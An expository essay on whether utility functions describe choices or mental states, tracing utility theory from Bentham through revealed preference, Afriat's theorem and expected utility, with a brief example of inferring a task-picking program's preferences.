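# Mentalist and behaviorist readings of utility, in economics and in arguments about AI

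## What a utility function is and two ways to read it

In economics, a utility function represents an agent's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a committee. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers, investors and voters, and writers on advanced artificial intelligence have adopted the same mathematics to describe what an AI system might aim at. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about what the numbers describe. Some economists and philosophers think they summarize how an agent chooses, while others think they describe something in the agent that makes it choose that way.

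### Rankings and numbers

Suppose that Ana likes coffee better than tea and tea better than water. The textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, Ana ticks one of three boxes: she prefers the first, she prefers the second, or she finds them equally desirable. If her answers meet two conditions, they form a preference relation, which ranks the options in pairs. The notation x ≽ y means that Ana finds x at least as desirable as y.

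- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference means ranking the options equally, which is different from having no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She need not regard the two losses as equal, since she may have no ranking of them.

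Transitivity rules out inconsistent answers. Ana's questionnaire has three questions with three possible answers each, so there are 27 ways to answer all three, and only 13 are transitive. Real people often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 questions, one for each pair from a list of nine holiday packages. Of the roughly 1,300 sets of answers collected by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation. A quarter of the participants gave intransitive answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with its features listed in a different order. Many economists still assume transitivity as a simplification, or treat it as a standard that a rational person's preferences should meet.

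A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For Ana, the numbers 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water will do. If she had instead preferred coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, no numbers would do, because u(coffee) would have to be larger than itself. With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are all it takes, and Osborne and Rubinstein's proof is a recipe. Find the option or options at the bottom of the ranking and give them 1. Set them aside, find the bottom of what remains, give that 2, and go on until nothing is left. (With infinitely many options the recipe can fail, and economists usually add a technical condition, continuity, to guarantee that a function exists.)

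The recipe yields 3, 2 and 1 for Ana's drinks, but 100, 7 and 0 represent her ranking just as well because they are in the same order. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, illustrates this with Jill, who writes her options on lined paper with the better ones in higher rows. Any numbering that gives higher rows larger numbers is a utility function for Jill, and the numbers are arbitrary apart from their order.

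Utility of this kind is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers carries information. The step from tea to coffee is the same size as the step from water to tea in the first set of numbers, and more than thirteen times as large in the second. Both sets fit everything Ana has told us, so she has told us nothing about the size of the steps.

Utility is cardinal when the size of the differences between the numbers carries information. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one can compare differences. For example, the difference between 41 and 43 degrees equals the difference between 27 and 29. On a ratio scale, such as length, one can also say that 12 metres is twice 6. If Ana's 3, 2 and 1 were interval measurements, we could replace them with 50, 40 and 30, which keep the steps equal, but no longer with 100, 7 and 0. Economists need more than a ranking of drinks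 to get interval measurements. The standard method uses her preferences among gambles and leads to expected utility, the sum of an act's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

### What the numbers describe

Coffee has the higher utility number because Ana prefers it. Hausman warns against reversing this and saying that she takes the coffee because it has more utility. Utility is not a substance in the coffee that she is trying to obtain. Behaviorists and mentalists can agree on this, at least about the modern use of the word. It leaves open whether an economist who writes that Ana prefers coffee is describing her choices or something in her.

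Osborne and Rubinstein treat preferences as a description of a person's "mental attitude, outside the context of any choice". They point out that you can have preferences about the weather, or about what you would have done 3,000 years ago. By contrast, Hausman quotes the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as saying that in the standard approach, "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

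Behaviorism about utility is the view that statements about preference and utility describe only how an agent chooses or would choose. Mentalism is the view that preference and utility refer to real states of the agent that help to cause its choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends mentalism and compares these states to electrons, which physicists accept as real although they see only the traces electrons leave.

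The two views lead to different readings of the axioms. Hausman notes that if preferring is just choosing, preferences cannot be incomplete, because a person who faces two options always does something, even if only walking away. A mentalist can say that the person who had to pick between the pyramids and the pandas did so without having a preference.

### Evidence, meaning and existence

"Only choices matter" can be a claim about three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

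1. Evidence: only choices count as evidence for or against a theory about preferences.
2. Meaning: such a theory has no content beyond the choices it implies, so that two theories with the same implications for choice are really one theory.
3. Existence: choices and patterns of choice are the only things in the theory that we should believe in, and the utility function is a bookkeeping device.

Dietrich and List argue that the first claim does not commit anyone to the others. Archaeologists have little to go on except pots and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist whose only data are supermarket receipts may hold that the receipts are evidence of what shoppers want. The term "revealed preference", which economists use for preferences inferred from choices, suggests this view, since what a choice reveals is presumably something other than the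 choice.

One reason to accept even the first claim is a division of labour in which economists study choices and psychologists study everything else. Dietrich and List find this a little ad hoc but not incoherent. They object that the kinds of evidence a science can use change over time. Better instruments and experiments have repeatedly let scientists observe what their predecessors could only guess at, and Dietrich and List see no reason why verbal reports or brain measurements should stay off limits to economists permanently.

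The claims about meaning and existence are also independent of each other. Someone might grant that "Ana prefers coffee" means more than any list of her purchases, and still treat the extra meaning as a useful fiction to which nothing in Ana corresponds. An economist might insist that "prefers" in a demand model just means "chooses", and still believe that people have minds. Radical behaviorists deny that mental states belong in economics as a science, but Dietrich and List do not accuse even them of denying in everyday life that people have minds.

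The step from evidence to existence is the weakest, because it assumes that whatever we cannot observe does not exist, and we don't assume that about electrons. Rejecting this step does not show that preferences are real, so mentalists need a separate argument. Dietrich and List base theirs on the role of preferences in the best economic theories.

### Choices, dispositions, feelings and brains

The words "or would choose" in the definition of behaviorism above extend preference beyond the choices an agent has made. The strictest version of behaviorism counts only those past choices. On that version, Ana has no preference between tea and water until someone offers her both, and an economist could do little more than report what she has chosen. Some theorists, including Ken Binmore, therefore appeal to dispositions, so that Ana prefers tea to water if she would take the tea when offered both.

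This repairs the definition, but it gives up the observability that drew many economists to behaviorism, because nobody can observe a choice that no one makes. Hausman's example is King Charles, who does not decide whether the United States stays in NATO. How he would choose if it were up to him is no easier to observe than which outcome he prefers.

Actual choices have their own problem, because they may not reflect what the chooser prefers. In *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, his lecture notes for doctoral students, Dean (2015) gives the example of buying a bottle of wine in a large shop. The bottle is almost certainly not his favourite in the shop, because he has not searched all the shelves. Dean concludes that "he chose x over y, so he prefers x to y" is not true by definition but depends on a model of the chooser, which can be wrong.

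A disposition is also less than a mentalist wants. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if you dropped it, and there is a further fact about its structure that explains why. The behaviorist stops at the fragility, while the mentalist claims that there is a structure and that the word "preference" refers to it. Guala, in *Preferences*, draws a related contrast between saying that preferences are behaviour and saying that behaviour manifests them. (He ends up in neither camp: he takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes underneath.)

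In treating preferences as mental states, Dietrich and List consider only what preferences do, and leave aside what it is like to have them. A preference in this sense need not be a feeling. Ana may prefer coffee tonight because she has a long drive ahead, even if she dislikes the taste. Dietrich and List also distinguish preferences from brain processes. They reject the hope of some neuroeconomists, who study decisions by measuring the brain, that descriptions of neurons will one day replace talk of preferences. In their view, preferences relate to the brain much as a program relates to the chips it runs on. You can know what the program does, and why it gave a particular output, without knowing much about the chips.

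That comparison leads to functionalism, the form of mentalism on which a state is a preference because of its causal role, whatever it consists of. Beliefs represent how things are and preferences move the agent to act, so any state that moves the agent to act is a preference. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing this role is a sign of a mental state. Guala traces functionalism to early work on artificial intelligence, and on this view silicon chips or vacuum tubes could realize a mind just as flesh and blood could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other mentalists, who credit humans and perhaps higher animals with preferences but deny them to machines, however much a machine's behaviour looks like choice. Guala worries that functionalism makes mentalism too easy to satisfy, because if a preference is just whatever plays the preference role, it is hard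 to see what economists were disagreeing about.

### A program that picks short tasks

Mentalists and behaviorists disagreed, among other things, about what to expect in a new situation. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. A rule of politeness against taking the largest apple fits them, and so does a more complicated ranking that covers both the apple and the setting in which he takes it. His choices at the table are consistent with both explanations, but his answer to a question, or his choices when he eats alone, might show which is right.

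Suppose a program receives two tasks at a time and carries out one of them. In a thousand trials, it has always picked the shorter one. We would naturally say that it prefers shorter tasks, and a utility function equal to minus the task's length in minutes represents every pick it made.

For a behaviorist, "it prefers short tasks" is a short description of those thousand picks, usually with a prediction that the program would choose the same way from other pairs. A mentalist who uses the sentence also claims that some state of the program ranks tasks by how long they take and helps to produce the picks. A functionalist would count that state as a preference. A mentalist who thinks only living creatures have preferences would not call it one, but could accept the whole account of the mechanism.

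Other mechanisms would have left the same record. Perhaps the short tasks always came with short descriptions, and the program compares word counts. We could test this by offering it a ten-minute task described in three hundred words and a two-hour task described in five. It should take the ten-minute task if its internal ranking is by duration, and the two-hour task if the ranking is by word count. A behaviorist who extends the original utility function predicts the ten-minute task, but the thousand picks don't support that extension over one based on word count, which fits them equally well.

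Mentalism does not automatically lead to better predictions, because saying that a program has some internal state predicts nothing until somebody says which state. But it does give a reason to look inside. If a stored estimate of duration helps to cause the pick, then an engineer should be able to reverse the pick by changing the estimate. Someone who accepts the claim about evidence has to ignore that experiment, while someone who accepts only the claim about meaning can use it as a clue to what the program will choose next.

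Suppose finally that the engineer leaves the program alone but swaps the labels, so that the two-hour task is labeled "ten minutes" and the ten-minute task is labeled "two hours". If the program ranks tasks by estimated duration and takes its estimates from the labels, it will now pick the two-hour task every time. A mentalist would say that its preference is the same but its information is wrong. A behaviorist who describes the tasks by their real length has to say that the preference has reversed. A behaviorist who describes them by their labels can avoid saying this, but has to explain why the labels are the right description, and the obvious explanation is that the program's estimates depend on them.

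## From measured pleasure to consistent choice, 1789–1967

Economists started out as mentalists about utility. They thought that utility was a quantity of pleasure and that pleasure moved people to act, a much more specific view than the one Dietrich and List defend today. Later economists stopped identifying utility with pleasure, then stopped treating it as a quantity, and by 1967 they had a theorem about which records of purchases a utility function can fit. Most of these steps were attempts to solve problems of measurement.

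### Utility as a quantity of pleasure

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined utility as the tendency of an object to produce pleasure or prevent pain. He called pain and pleasure our "two sovereign masters" and thought they set the standard of right and wrong and also determine what people actually do. Utility in this sense can explain a purchase, because expecting pleasure from a thing can cause someone to buy it.

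Bentham wanted legislators to judge an act by adding up its pleasures and subtracting its pains for each person affected. He wrote that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. A legislator should also consider whether the act's pleasures will lead to further pleasures or to pains. Bentham offered no unit of intensity, and he didn't expect anyone to do the whole calculation before every decision. He also noticed that people who value a piece of land consider how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon, but never how intense its pleasures will be, because that depends on how the particular owner uses it.

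In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons used pleasure to explain prices. He traced the value of goods to their utility, while many economists of his time traced it to the labour of producing them, and he called his theory a "Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". He had already written in 1866 that the amount of utility corresponds to the amount of pleasure, and that every appetite is sooner or later satiated. Suppose Ana has a lot of rice and few beans. A little more rice would give her hardly any pleasure, so she gains by trading rice for beans. She stops when the next bit of rice she would give up gives her as much pleasure as the beans she would get for it.

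Jevons treated these pleasures as magnitudes without saying what one unit of pleasure was. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed as the unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and argued that all such increases are equal. He reasoned that if someone preferred one of them to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure. It would then consist of at least two noticeable steps, so it couldn't be the smallest. The argument works only if people always prefer one thing to another because it contains more pleasure, which Edgeworth assumed in a parenthesis. He admitted that the equality of the units was a first principle that nobody could prove.

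Edgeworth also imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve would give her total happiness over the period. (The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived this idea in the 1990s.) No such instrument existed, and Edgeworth conceded that "we cannot count the golden sands of life". He thought we could at least observe that there is more pleasure in one place and less in another.

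Edgeworth's book opens by arguing that mathematics can be useful without numerical data. If a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c, whatever their sizes. Similarly, to find out whether a quantity is at its maximum, one needs to know only whether a small change would raise or lower it, not by how much. This gave Edgeworth a reason to think that if economics is mostly about people seeking a maximum, perhaps it could do without a unit of pleasure.

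### Keeping only the order

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto took this step in the early twentieth century, and in 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen worked out a theory of demand on that basis. Hands (2007) writes in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* that Hicks and Allen thought none of Pareto's contributions was more important than replacing measurable utility with a scale of preferences.

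Suppose Ana ranks combinations of rice and beans by multiplying the kilos of rice, x, by the kilos of beans, y. She is then indifferent between (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 3), since each product is 12. Economists call the line through all such combinations an indifference curve. If we square these utility numbers, each of these combinations gets 144 instead of 12, but they are still tied and the curve is the same.

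The rate at which Ana would swap one good for the other also stays the same. With x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans, she would give up at most y/x kilos of beans per kilo of rice for a little more rice. With 2.5 kilos of rice and 5 kilos of beans, that rate is 2. She could improve on this bundle by buying a little more of one good and a little less of the other, unless rice costs exactly twice as much per kilo as beans. So we can work out what she will buy from the slopes of her indifference curves, without saying how much pleasure a kilo of rice gives her.

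Jevons's point about satiation is harder to keep, because a ranking can't show whether extra rice brings less and less utility. If Ana has 4 kilos of beans, her utility numbers for 1, 2 and 3 kilos of rice are 4, 8 and 12, so each extra kilo adds the same amount. If we square the numbers we get 16, 64 and 144, and the second extra kilo adds more than the first. If we take square roots we get 2, 2.83 and 3.46, and it adds less. All three sets of numbers describe the same ranking. Hicks and Allen instead assumed that as Ana moves along one indifference curve towards more rice and fewer beans, she will give up fewer beans for each further kilo of rice.

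In the standard history, as Hands summarizes it, economists made this change because critics had discredited the pleasure theory and might discredit economics along with it. Eugen Slutsky, who helped develop the new theory of demand, wrote in 1915 that economics had to be independent of psychological assumptions to be secure. Hands adds that scientists had changed their minds about what counts as an observation. John Stuart Mill, a strict empiricist, had accepted introspection as a form of observation, but by the early twentieth century this was no longer respectable. The theory of the individual shopper lost very little when economists abandoned the pleasure theory. They could no longer compare one person's utility with another's, but Hands notes that almost none of the early theorists had thought they needed such comparisons to explain what a single person buys.

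The ordinal theory solved the measurement problem by removing the need to measure utility. It did not settle whether preferences are in the mind, since a ranking can be as mental as a pleasure, as it is for Osborne and Rubinstein.

### Samuelson in 1938 and 1948

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that the ordinal theorists had not gone far enough. If we can't know by introspection how utility behaves, he asked, how can we know how the slopes of indifference curves behave? He saw no reason to accept the assumption about swaps except that it led to plausible predictions about demand. He concluded that even the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

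Samuelson also made a point that helps the mentalists. Utility could explain behaviour as long as it was a psychological concept. Once economists stop believing in the psychology, "more utility" means only that Ana would buy the rice, so it is circular to say that she bought it because it had more utility for her. A mentalist might respond by looking for better psychology, but Samuelson built a theory of demand that did not mention utility.

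Samuelson based his theory on a few postulates about purchases, and the important one requires consistency. If Ana buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, then she never buys B when she could have afforded A. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Checking it requires only prices and quantities. Samuelson had not always wanted to avoid utility, though. In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Fievet (2021) points out that Samuelson's 1937 paper, now famous for its model of how people value the future, was mainly about measuring utility.

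In 1948 Samuelson returned to the theory and gave it its current name, revealed preference. The individual "guinea-pig", he wrote, "reveals his preference pattern", if he has a consistent one. He wanted to recover a shopper's indifference curves from what she buys. A shopper with such curves buys the bundle at which her swap rate equals the price ratio, so the prices at which she buys a bundle give the slope of the indifference curve through it. With enough purchases at different prices, we can join these slopes into a curve.

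For example, suppose Ana always spends half her money on rice and half on beans. If she buys x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans, a kilo of rice must cost y/x times as much as a kilo of beans. The curves whose downward slope is y/x everywhere are the ones along which xy stays constant. An economist with only her receipts would therefore draw the same map we drew above from her ranking. Samuelson credited Ian Little (1949) with an ingenious proof that the construction works for two goods, and offered an alternative.

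Samuelson's papers of 1938 and 1948 may not belong to one project. In *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, Stanley Wong challenges the premise that Samuelson's contributions are consistent with each other. Wong explains that in 1938 Samuelson wanted to dispense with utility and every other concept that did not correspond to something observable. In 1948 he used his theory to construct an indifference map, which belonged to the theory he had earlier criticized for its traces of utility.

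One can try to reconcile the two papers by reading "preference pattern" as a pattern in the purchases. Samuelson would then have dropped the psychological concept and later reused the word as shorthand for behaviour. But the verb "reveals" fits better if the purchases are evidence about preferences that the shopper has anyway, and a mentalist could then accept the whole method. The 1938 paper does not allow this second reading, since it was supposed to do without preferences altogether. So the papers share an axiom and a way of comparing costs, but use them for different purposes. Historians still discuss whether Samuelson changed his mind.

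### From pairs of purchases to Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that this is not enough. Suppose a shopper with 4 to spend chooses two of three goods and buys one unit of each.

| Prices of rice, beans and oil | What she buys | Rice and oil would cost | Rice and beans would cost | Beans and oil would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
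| 1, 2, 3 | rice and oil | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | rice and beans | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | beans and oil | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the first purchase, she chose rice and oil over rice and beans, which were cheaper that day. In the second, she chose rice and beans over beans and oil, and in the third, she chose beans and oil over rice and oil. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because she bought each passed-over bundle only when she couldn't afford the one she chose over it. But the three choices form a cycle, so no ranking can place every chosen bundle above the one she passed over.

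Houthakker's strong axiom forbids circles of any length in revealed preferences. He showed that a shopper who satisfies it buys what someone maximizing an ordinal utility function would buy, so the theories with and without utility have the same implications for demand. For someone who thinks that a theory means no more than the choices it implies, the two are the same theory. But the result also weakens the case for banning utility, since no purchase could favour the theory without it.

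Houthakker's result concerns a complete demand function, which gives what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. Economists have only a finite list of purchases, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about such lists. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many results that grew out of Afriat's theorem.

On occasion t, the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys bundle bₜ. Any bundle b would cost pₜ·b at those prices. Buying bₜ reveals a preference for bₜ over b if b would have cost no more (pₜ·b ≤ pₜ·bₜ), and a strict preference if b would have cost less. The shopper's purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from one purchased bundle bₛ to another bₜ, buying bₜ does not reveal a strict preference for bₜ over bₛ.

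It is easy to see that a utility maximizer who always wants more passes. If she spent 10 on a bundle when another cost 8, she could have had the other one and a bit extra, so her bundle must have a higher utility number. A circle that contains such a step would require a number larger than itself. The surprising part of Afriat's theorem is the converse. It states that four claims about a list of purchases are equivalent:

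1. The purchases fit some preference relation that always ranks another bundle, as close as you like to any given one, above it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(bₛ − bₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. The purchases fit some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function.

The theorem would be trivial without the condition in the first claim. Someone who is indifferent between all bundles may buy anything, so a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits every possible list.

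In the third claim, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ converts money into utility at that occasion's prices. The inequality limits how much better another bundle can be, given how much more it would have cost. A computer can quickly find such numbers or establish that there are none. Dziewulski and colleagues use these numbers to construct a utility function that assigns to each bundle b the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(b − bₜ) across all purchases t.

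A concave utility function gives a mixture of two bundles at least the weighted average of their utilities. Many conceivable preferences have no such function. But the first claim implies the fourth, so purchases that fit any preferences of the first kind also fit a concave function. No finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets can therefore show that the shopper's preferences lack one.

### A pair of purchases that fails

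Suppose Ana has 10 to spend on each of two days. On the first day, rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written (4, 2). On the second day, rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and she buys (2, 4).

On the first day, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8. She spent 10 on (4, 2) instead, which revealed a strict preference for (4, 2). On the second day, (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, but she spent 10 on (2, 4), which revealed the opposite preference. Together the two choices violate GARP. The numbers in Afriat's third claim therefore cannot exist, because they would have to satisfy both u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, and each bundle would then have a lower utility than the other.

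In 1973, Afriat proposed the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which measures how badly choices like Ana's violate GARP. Andrews (2026) explains the index in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes the same tests for language models. We multiply every budget by a number e when deciding which bundles Ana passed over, and look for the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. With e = 0.9, we count a bundle as passed over only if it cost at most 9. Both alternatives cost 8, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, each alternative costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and GARP holds. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

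Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has raised concerns about common interpretations of the index, such as the reading that Ana wastes a fifth of her money. The index also has a technical flaw, since it can equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose that on the second day Ana had bought 3⅓ kilos of each good. This bundle costs 10 at either day's prices, so her first purchase still reveals a preference for (4, 2) over it, and her second reveals a strict preference the other way. But if we shrink the budgets by any amount, the first comparison no longer holds and the contradiction disappears.

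Other indices avoid this flaw by measuring how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. In the original example, a trader could buy (2, 4) for 8 at the first day's prices and sell it to Ana for 10 at the second day's. The trader could also buy (4, 2) for 8 at the second day's prices and sell it to her for 10 at the first day's, for a total profit of 4.

### A pair of purchases that passes

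Now suppose that Ana buys (2.5, 5) when the prices are 2 and 1, and (5, 2.5) when they are 1 and 2. Each time, she spends 10 and can't afford the other bundle, which costs 12.5. Neither purchase therefore reveals a preference between the two bundles, and GARP holds. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function fits her choices.

The function U = xy is one. Someone who maximizes it spends half her money on each good, which is 5 on rice and 5 on beans, and that gives exactly these two bundles. Afriat's construction gives another. If we set both utilities to 0 and both conversion factors to 1, the inequalities require only that 0 ≤ 2.5, and the function is

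V = min(2x + y − 10, x + 2y − 10).

On the first day Ana can afford only bundles with 2x + y ≤ 10, so V is at most 0. V is exactly 0 at (2.5, 5), so she could not have done better by this standard. The same reasoning applies on the second day.

Both functions fit everything she bought, but they disagree about the bundle (3.5, 3.5), which she could not afford on either day.

| Bundle | Cost at prices 2 and 1 | Cost at prices 1 and 2 | U = xy | V |
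|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 5) | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| (5, 2.5) | 12.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 12.25 | 0.5 |

According to U, Ana likes (2.5, 5) better than (3.5, 3.5), but according to V she likes it less. U and V therefore differ more than the two sets of numbers for her drinks, 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0, which gave the same ranking.

More purchases can rule out some utility functions. At prices of 3 and 2 and an income of 12, someone who maximizes U buys (2, 3), while someone who maximizes V buys (2.4, 2.4). If Ana buys (2, 3), we can discard V. But Afriat's construction then gives a new function, with three parts instead of two, that fits all three purchases and still ranks some bundles she has never bought differently than U does. Andrews makes the general point that many utility functions may be consistent with the same finite data.

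A person's choices can also fit a utility function without her using one. Suppose that every week Ana puts half her money in an envelope marked "rice" and half in an envelope marked "beans", and spends the money in each on that food. She never compares bundles, but she will pass GARP on any number of budgets, because her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximizes xy, the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans. A mentalist who inferred from this that she had a ranking of bundles in her head would be wrong.

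In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this sort of theory with physics. Physicists find it useful to say that Galileo's ball rolls down the inclined plane "as if to minimize the integral of action", even though the ball doesn't calculate any integrals, because the description helps them formulate predictable regularities. Samuelson connected this with his first papers on revealed preference, in which he had asked what a scientist gains by describing behaviour as the solution to a maximizing problem.

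Nobody seriously thinks the ball is calculating, but Ana might really be comparing bundles. To find out, we could put (2.5, 5) and (3.5, 3.5) on a table and tell her to take one for free. If she has been ranking bundles, she can use that ranking to choose. The envelopes won't help her, because there is no money to divide.

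## Expected utility and what its axioms show, 1926–1957

Ana's ranking of drinks and her grocery receipts show the order of her preferences but not the size of the gaps between them. We can learn more from her choices between gambles. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way to measure utility on an interval scale from such choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a better-known method in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage drew on both in 1954. Their theorems made utility cardinal again, and economists had to ask whether they were once more measuring something in the mind.

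### The formula

Suppose you win £10 if a fair coin lands heads and lose £4 if it lands tails. If we weight each payoff by its chance, we get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses this bet to introduce expected utility. The new formula replaces pounds with utilities, and objective chances with credences, which are the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act a,

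EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(sₐ).

The sum runs over the possible states s of the world. Cr(s) is the agent's credence that s is the actual state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent takes action a in that state.

For example, suppose Ana's credence in rain is 0.8. Leaving her umbrella at home has a utility of 1 if she stays dry and 0 if she gets wet, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps her dry, and has a utility of 0.7 in any weather. She maximizes expected utility by taking it. This calculation assumes the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, and von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to obtain such numbers from preferences.

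### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented their theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns gambles with known probabilities. We can write pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B. The original list of axioms looked rather different from the one that most authors use today, which has four. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions on Ana's ranking of drinks, now applied to gambles. The other two are new:

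- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity requires that no outcome be so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If A is 100 dollars, B is 40 dollars and C is death, then Ana must be willing to accept some tiny risk of death to get 100 dollars instead of 40. Plenty of people accept a small risk of death when they drive across town to save ten dollars on groceries, so the requirement is less absurd than it sounds.

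Suppose a coin toss decides Ana's drink. On tails she gets water. On heads she gets either coffee or tea, and she must choose which before the toss. She prefers coffee to tea, and her choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so independence requires her to choose coffee.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in the early 1950s in which many people violate independence. First, they choose between a million dollars for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. Then they choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people take the latter. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million), and the second requires the opposite. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation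 Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cite experiments from 1979 in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky consistently found such violations.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a function of a certain form describes them.

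We can find Ana's utilities by asking her about gambles. We start by setting u(0 dollars) = 0 and u(100 dollars) = 1. Suppose she is indifferent between 40 dollars for sure and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The two options must then have the same expected utility, so

u(40) = 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5.

If she is also indifferent between 15 dollars for sure and an even chance of 40 dollars or nothing, then u(15) = 0.25.

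From these numbers, we can work out how Ana should rank gambles we have not asked her about. Suppose a coin toss will give her 40 dollars or 15 dollars. For her, 40 dollars is as good as a 50% chance of 100 dollars, and 15 dollars is as good as a 25% chance of 100 dollars. By independence, we can replace each prize with the equivalent gamble. The toss is then as good as a 37.5% chance of 100 dollars, and 0.375 is also its expected utility. She should therefore prefer the toss to a 35% chance of 100 dollars.

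The general proof works the same way. Continuity guarantees that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Independence lets us replace any complicated gamble with an equally good gamble between those two outcomes. Of two such gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any other function that works has the form v = αu + β, where α is positive. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 180 and add 32, getting nothing has a utility of 32, 40 dollars has 122 and 100 dollars has 212, and 122 is still halfway between the other two. The theorem therefore fixes utility up to its scale and zero point, just as temperature is fixed once we choose Celsius or Fahrenheit. Squaring the numbers, which preserved the ordinal ranking of rice and beans, would now change the preferences they represent.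 It would lower u(40) to 0.25 but leave the even chance of 100 dollars with an expected utility of 0.5, so Ana would have to prefer the chance.

### Getting probabilities from preferences too

In most decisions nobody tells the agent the probabilities. Ramsey had already shown in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, how to infer an agent's degrees of belief as well as her utilities. His method, which *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes, starts with a proposition that Ana doesn't care about for its own sake and considers as likely to be true as false.

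Suppose the proposition is that a certain coin will land heads. Ana prefers 100 dollars to nothing, but doesn't mind whether she gets it on heads or on tails. If she thought one side more likely, she would want the money on that side, so she must consider the two equally likely. We can now use this coin to measure her utilities as before, without assuming that it is fair. Once we have the utilities, we can measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between 15 dollars for sure and 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow, then her credence in rain must be 0.25, since that is the utility of 15 dollars.

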